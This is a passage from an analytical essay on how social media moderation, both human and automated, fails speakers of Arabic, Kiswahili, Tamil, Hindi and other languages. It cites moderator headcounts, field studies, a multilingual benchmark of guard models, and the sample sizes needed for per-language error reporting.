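Reports under the Act also include numbers of human moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares these with estimates of how much people post in each language. Relative to the volume of posts, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. Millions of people in the EU use X and other smaller platforms in languages that have no moderators.

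The number of moderators per post varies by language. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times more common, according to The Media Leader, a trade publication. YouTube gave most of the languages it covers more moderators per post than it gave English.

Moderator headcounts can overstate or understate the gap in protection between English and other languages. Some English-speaking moderators review posts that a machine has translated from other languages, so fewer reviewers may be working on English posts than the headcounts imply. Equal numbers of reviewers per post would not give equal protection, because reviewers spend more of their time on harmless posts where detectors are weak. In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent a large share of engagement with hateful German tweets, while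 Arabic needed at least ten times as many. With the staff that Twitter reported, moderation would have meaningfully reduced this engagement in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

### Abuse left up and ordinary speech removed

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, has studied moderation in four languages. It interviewed moderators, company staff and campaigners, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

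In North Africa, contractors give moderators posts from any Arab country, whatever dialect the moderators speak. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a water bottle in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language. Content creators said that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar", an everyday expression of prayer and joy that also appears in terrorist propaganda. About half of the users who had reported posts were dissatisfied with the platform's response.

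Elswah (2024) reports in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* that the Kiswahili word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but usually means "gay" in Kenya, and that the Nairobi companies that moderate Kiswahili posts hire only Kenyans. A moderator could therefore mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for abuse. Abuse can also stay up after users report it. A Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated a relative, and nothing happened for a month. The account was gone within two hours after the creator emailed a contact at Meta.

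*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), which compares all four languages, describes a user who experienced both errors. The platform left harassing messages online despite repeated reports, but removed screenshots of them that the user posted.

Tamil speakers from oppressed castes said that platforms left up well-known slurs against them. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok already list caste as a protected category, according to The News Minute, so American rules that do not mention caste, which some users blamed, can't be the whole explanation. Translation may be part of it. Some moderators received Tamil posts machine-translated into English and were not told the original language, and translation can easily turn a slur into an ordinary word. In a survey described in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers judged translated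 Mandarin posts differently from native speakers.

Adapting rules to each region also creates problems, including for women. TikTok moderators told Elswah that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but allow it from Tunisia.

These accounts are good evidence that both errors happen and how, but they don't show how often. In the surveys, 58% of Tamil users and 22% of Kiswahili users said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Nobody checked whether those decisions were mistaken, the participants were not a random sample, and there was no English-speaking group for comparison. The studies also give no separate figures for people attacked for both caste and gender.

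### Words and behaviour

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, proposes that both kinds of failure occur because detectors judge a message by its vocabulary and form instead of by what it does. A request to keep a chat secret from one's mother is sinister from an unknown adult and harmless from a sibling planning a surprise, though the words are identical. The paper argues that requests for secrecy, demands for money and threats occur in every language, so a detector that looked for such acts would serve languages more equally than one that had learned particular words.

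The researchers tested whether current detectors rely on form by running five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as those that quote hate speech to protest against it. The table shows four of the languages. In the last two columns, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PolyGuard's score is the chance that it rates a random hateful case above a random harmless one, and the annotators' score is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones.

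| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: ranking | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

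The systems performed reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful.

Some of the evidence closely fits the explanation. The simplest system, a keyword list, caught hate mostly by matching identity words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. The detectors that missed most of the misogynoir aimed at Black women in technology also seemed to react to individual words.

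For the guard models the cause is less clear, because a system can also fail by not understanding the language. That would explain the Arabic and Hindi results better. Moving from the smallest guard model to the two larger ones raised the average ranking score from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages but hardly changed it in those two. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that models and text-processing methods designed around English work poorly for languages with complex word forms or mixed speech, however much data they get. The test can't separate these possible causes. It also used guard models outside their purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot, and had only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate in each language.

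The researchers acknowledge that their more ambitious claim, that detecting behaviour would be fairer, remains untested because suitable test sets do not exist. All three have ties to a company that develops such detectors, though they tested none of its products and released their code.

I think the idea suits scams and grooming better than misogyny. Egyptian annotators and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed over the comment about the hijab, but presumably not over what the woman was doing, so describing the act more precisely would not have settled whether it was sexist.

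### What a useful disclosure would contain

An overall figure can look excellent while one group of users gets almost no protection. Suppose a platform has a million posts in two languages, and 1% of the posts in each break its rules.

| | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,800 (20%) | 900 (90%) | 2,700 (27%) |
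| Harmless posts removed | 891 (0.1%) | 990 (1%) | 1,881 (0.2%) |
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.5% |

In language B, the platform misses nine in ten violating posts, and about ten of every eleven posts it removes are harmless. The overall accuracy of 99.5% does not show either problem. The same thing can happen within one language if a detector catches most attacks on women but few on Dalit women.

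A useful report would give false negatives and false positives separately, for each language in each country and for each combined target group large enough to measure. Reporting only one type of error can change which group appears better treated. The smallest guard model in the October test flagged 23% of harmless Hindi cases and 41% of harmless English ones, but it missed 72% of the Hindi hate and 15% of the English.

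The number of posts behind each error rate also matters. If a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 posts per language, the best and worst measured rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average, by chance alone. By the paper's calculations, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is ten points worse, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. These counts apply separately to hateful and harmless posts.

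Platforms can find wrongful removals by rereading the posts they removed, but they can find the hateful posts they missed only by reading a sample of the posts they left up. If 0.3% of posts are hateful, a random sample needs about 67,000 posts to include 200 hateful ones. Labeling that sample would cost about $34,000 per language at the rate Rahman and colleagues paid, which was 51 cents a tweet for three labels. A large platform could easily afford that.

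Measuring hate against combined groups takes a larger sample. If one hateful post in 20 attacked Black women, the sample would have to be 20 times larger. A platform could instead read more of the posts that its detector scores highly, or more replies to Black women in public life, while keeping a small random sample of everything else. It can correct for the uneven selection as long as it records how likely each post was to enter the sample.

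The report should also include the rules the platform used to count errors, because abuse that those rules allow is not counted as an error. According to Glitch, most companies covered by the UK's Online Safety Act have no policy that mentions misogynoir, and changes to Meta's rules now let users refer to Black women as property. If that is right, Meta would not count a detector's failure to remove such a post as an error.
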